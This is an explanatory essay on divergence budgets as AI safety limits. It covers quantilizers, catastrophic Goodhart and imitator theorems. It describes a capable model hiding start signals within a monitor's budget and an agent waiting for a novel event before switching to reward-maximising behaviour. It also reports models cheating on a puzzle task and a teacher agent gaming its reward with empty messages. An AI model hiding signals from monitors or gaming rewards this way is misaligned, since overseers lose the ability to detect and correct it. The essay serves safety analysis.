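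This reply is convincing for contrived backdoors but less convincing for ordinary software, where insecure choices are common. A developer who relies on a small budget therefore also needs to know how often the reference model makes harmful choices by accident.

### How far a budget can raise the chance of harm

Let b be the probability of some bad event when the reference model writes the text, and a its probability when the capable model does. The earlier bound on a monitor's tests then applies to the event as well:

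a·log2(a/b) + (1−a)·log2((1−a)/(1−b)) ≤ D(P‖Q)

A simpler version follows because the entropy of a yes-or-no event is at most 1 bit:

a ≤ (D(P‖Q) + 1) / log2(1/b)

For a budget of 2 bits and an event with a one-in-a-million probability under Q, the simple version limits the event's probability under the capable model to 15%, and the exact version limits it to 12.8%. The capable model can reach the exact limit by writing one of Q's harmful texts 12.8% of the time and one of Q's harmless texts otherwise, keeping Q's relative frequencies within each group.

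Max-divergence gives a much stricter limit. With a limit of r bits, no text can be more than 2^r times as likely as it is under Q. The same bound applies to any event, so with 2 bits, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under Q can rise to at most four in a million.

| Budget, bits | KL limit for a one-in-a-million event | KL limit for a one-in-a-trillion event | Max-divergence: largest increase for any event |
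|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 0.04% | 1.007 times |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 1.07 times |
| 1 | 6.8% | 3.0% | 2 times |
| 2 | 12.8% | 5.8% | 4 times |
| 10 | 55% | 27% | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 100% | 53% | about 1 million times |

The KL limits are weak because they depend on the logarithm of the event's probability under Q. If the event were a million times rarer under Q, the limit in every row of the table would still be roughly a third to a half of its current value.

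Under a sampling-distribution budget, the bad event can also be something the receiver does after decoding the text. Suppose the receiver checks 1,000 answers for a start signal. Ordinary answers can contain the signal by accident, so to keep the chance of a false start below 1%, it can appear in only about one in 100,000 of Q's answers. Sending it with certainty then takes almost 17 bits rather than one. With a KL budget of 10 bits for that answer, the capable model can send the signal with a probability of at most 66%. With a max-divergence budget of 10 bits, the limit is about 1%.

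A max-divergence limit also restricts useful work more than a KL limit of the same size. Four bits of KL divergence can raise a success rate from 0.1% to 50%, but 4 bits of max-divergence can raise it only to 1.6%. To succeed every time, the model needs the same number of bits under either measure.

### Quantilizers

An agent that always picks the action with the highest score will exploit any mistake in the scoring. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI told to win money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. It introduces the quantilizer, a more cautious agent proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor.

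A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the texts the reference model might write. It ranks the actions by score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping those actions' relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it tends toward always picking the highest-scoring action.

Suppose the reference model writes a working program in half of its attempts. A quantilizer with q = ¼ and an accurate ranking always writes a working program. Each program in the top quarter becomes four times as likely as under the reference model, and the others never appear. The max-divergence is therefore log2(1/q), which is 2 bits here.

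Because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the expected harm is also limited, as long as harm is never negative:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the base distribution

If one in a million of the reference model's programs would cause a disaster, at most four in a million of the quantilizer's programs would. This limit holds even if the ranking is bad or an untrusted model produced it. Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on how much more likely an action can become.

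If the capable model does the ranking, the output can carry at most log2(1/q) hidden bits. A quantilizer is roughly equivalent to an agent that can only make a choice of that many bits. In a long list of random texts from the reference model, the first one in the top quarter is, on average, the fourth, and naming its position takes about 2 bits. For the top fraction q, the position is around 1/q, and naming it takes about log2(1/q) bits plus a small constant.

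Despite this, a quantilizer can be safer than an AI whose output is restricted to a few bits. The quantilizer's bits choose among the reference model's own texts, so their effect depends on what that model writes. The list of texts must also be random and outside the capable model's control, or the capable model could arrange for a harmful text to be on it.

The guarantee gets weaker as the task gets harder. If the reference model finds a certain proof once in a billion attempts, q has to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to find it reliably. The limit on harm then doesn't rule out any disaster with a probability of one in a billion or more under the reference model. A quantilizer is useful only when good answers are much more common than disasters.

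Drawing 1,000 drafts and keeping the best one approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000, but doing the same for q = 1/1,000,000,000 would take a billion drafts, which is far too much compute. In a reply to a reader, the research organisation Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### When the possible damage has no ceiling

The probability of a bad event does not measure how bad it is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this problem for rewards in reinforcement learning in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the measured reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and ask whether a KL limit stops a model from raising its reward through the error.

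The answer depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve e^(−tx) with t > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed with a finite average, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

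Suppose the reference model's chance of a reward above x is 1/x². Its reward then exceeds one million once in a trillion texts. A trained model that raises this chance to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.0002 bits. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less divergence. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, adding 10 to the average would take at least 11 bits.

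If the error is heavy-tailed and true usefulness isn't, such a model gets an enormous reward but is no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove that if error and usefulness are light-tailed and independent of each other, and usefulness has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes the model more and more useful. They say the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

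Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a matching limit for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The average reward can rise by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. If the reward is normally distributed, a budget of 10 nats allows a rise of up to about 4.5 standard deviations.

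Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models. Most of their tests showed light tails, though one on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that one of these models scored unusually highly. A chat model that wrote the best such text 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats, because the text was so unlikely to begin with, and would gain only 0.026 points of reward. They couldn't search every possible text, so a worse case may exist. Rewards for texts of limited length can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but their distribution can behave as if it were heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

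The theorem doesn't require the quantity to be a reward, so it also applies to damage. If the damage from the reference model's texts has a heavy tail, as financial losses do, no KL budget above zero limits the expected damage. A max-divergence budget of r bits still limits it to 2^r times the reference model's expected damage.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but models can still cheat to earn it. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models to solve a number puzzle by writing code, with KL penalties weighted at 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The models cheated in more than 96% of cases at every weight, compared with 1% for models trained with the paper's method, which also learns from human demonstrations.

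A simpler explanation than the paper's is that the penalties were too small. The paper argues that the penalty acts on single tokens while the important properties belong to the whole text, but the divergences of single tokens add up to the divergence of the whole text. If a solved puzzle earns one point, a weight of 0.01 lets a model diverge by up to 100 nats to earn it. *ARMOR* (2026) confirms that such small penalties are standard practice. It also tested a weight of 1.0, at which the penalty discouraged useful changes as much as useless ones.

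### When the reference model is itself an imitation

So far, the reference model's behaviour has been the standard for safety. But people usually trust a language model because it learned from human text, and it only approximates what the people who wrote that text would do. Cohen and colleagues show that a model can stay close to such an approximation and still behave very differently from those people.

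Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two short steps can't add up to a long distance. Suppose a careful person never deletes a certain file, while a model trained to imitate that person would delete it 1% of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitator is 0.014 bits, and this is the quantity that training makes small. A capable model that behaves just like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the model sometimes deletes the file and the person never does.

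The main theorem is about a more serious problem. It applies to an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of learning with unlimited computing power. The imitator treats every computer program as a candidate explanation of the person's behaviour. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ and loses weight when its predictions fail.

Let E be an event that has never happened before, and let U be the reward that the capable model tries to maximise. The theorem says that once E happens, there is a way of acting that earns almost the maximum reward, and whose total divergence from the imitator is less than

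K(E) + K(U) + K(s) + d bits

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, so simple things have a small K. The target reward times the probability the imitator gave to everything so far is s, and d is a small constant.

The proof pairs every candidate program with a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until E happens, and after that it predicts that the person will do whatever maximises U. The extra instructions make the copy at most Δ bits longer, where Δ is the number of bits in the formula. The copy's weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's, and data from before E can't change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to the reward-maximising behaviour, even if no human would act that way.

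If Δ were 100 bits, sampling from the imitator would practically never produce this behaviour. But a capable model with a total budget of 100 bits could adopt it permanently, because almost all the divergence comes from the switch. If the budget grew by 0.01 bits per token, the model could accumulate 100 bits by imitating perfectly for 10,000 tokens while it waited for a suitable event.

A max-divergence budget of the same size doesn't prevent this either, because the proof limits how much more likely each sequence of actions becomes, not just the average.

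More training data hardly helps. As the imitator sees more of the world, the simplest events that haven't happened yet become more complex, so the safe budget grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "it is now step T", which is always new when it happens. Some enormous values of T, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions, so some new events are still simple even after a very long time.

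They also show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure of difference, is a worse safeguard than limiting KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximise reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

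The theorem shows that a model can behave very badly within the cap on hidden bits. It doesn't affect the cap itself, which holds for any reference model. The theorem's main weakness is that Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and real language models may resemble it only loosely.

Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher talking to a student and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The base Mixtral model played the student and was also the teacher's reference model. They couldn't get the usual fixed penalty to work, because the agent either ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy or never learned to earn much reward. So they built a sampler that gave the agent a total budget of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) for each 256-token conversation.

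The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages because the student then sent empty replies, which the scoring software gave a neutral 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of its KL budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the reference model assigned a high probability to further empty turns, so continuing them added almost no divergence. With a 20-nat budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%.

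Doubling the length of the conversation to 512 tokens while keeping the same total budget halved the divergence per token. Yet empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on total divergence instead of divergence per token.

They also argue that the agent moved further from real human conversations than its budget suggests. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to such a student with repeated silence. This argument would be strong if the 10-nat agent were always silent, but it was only moderately successful at staying silent. For behaviour that occurs half the time, the bound on event probabilities gives odds of about one in 2 billion, and it is harder to be sure that real teachers are silent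 less often than that.

The experiment supports the theory's claim that switching to simple behaviour takes few bits. It doesn't test the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, and the behaviour involved, an awkward silence, is far less serious than a catastrophe.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person being imitated and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. Suppose one model gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The cautious imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.8, so it asks a human for help the other 20% of the time.

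If the set of models includes the correct model of the person, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any model within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the person. The correct model stays in the set with high probability if the set is large enough. The imitator's requests for help also become rare over time.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also acknowledge that the method would limit what a superhuman system could achieve. A commenter on their post similarly argues that people can recognise curing malaria as a good result even if they would never take the steps towards it themselves.

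Another reader suggests measuring the divergence at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation also has to look normal. By the data-processing inequality, summaries can't diverge from the reference model's by more than the full texts do, so the extra check helps only if the limit on summaries is tighter than the limit on texts. With a tight limit, the check might have detected the silent teacher, whose conversations would have had very odd summaries.

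A later proposal makes the agent more cautious instead of relying on a reference model. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes a very large negative reward is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, such an agent avoids novel schemes because it has a lot to lose.
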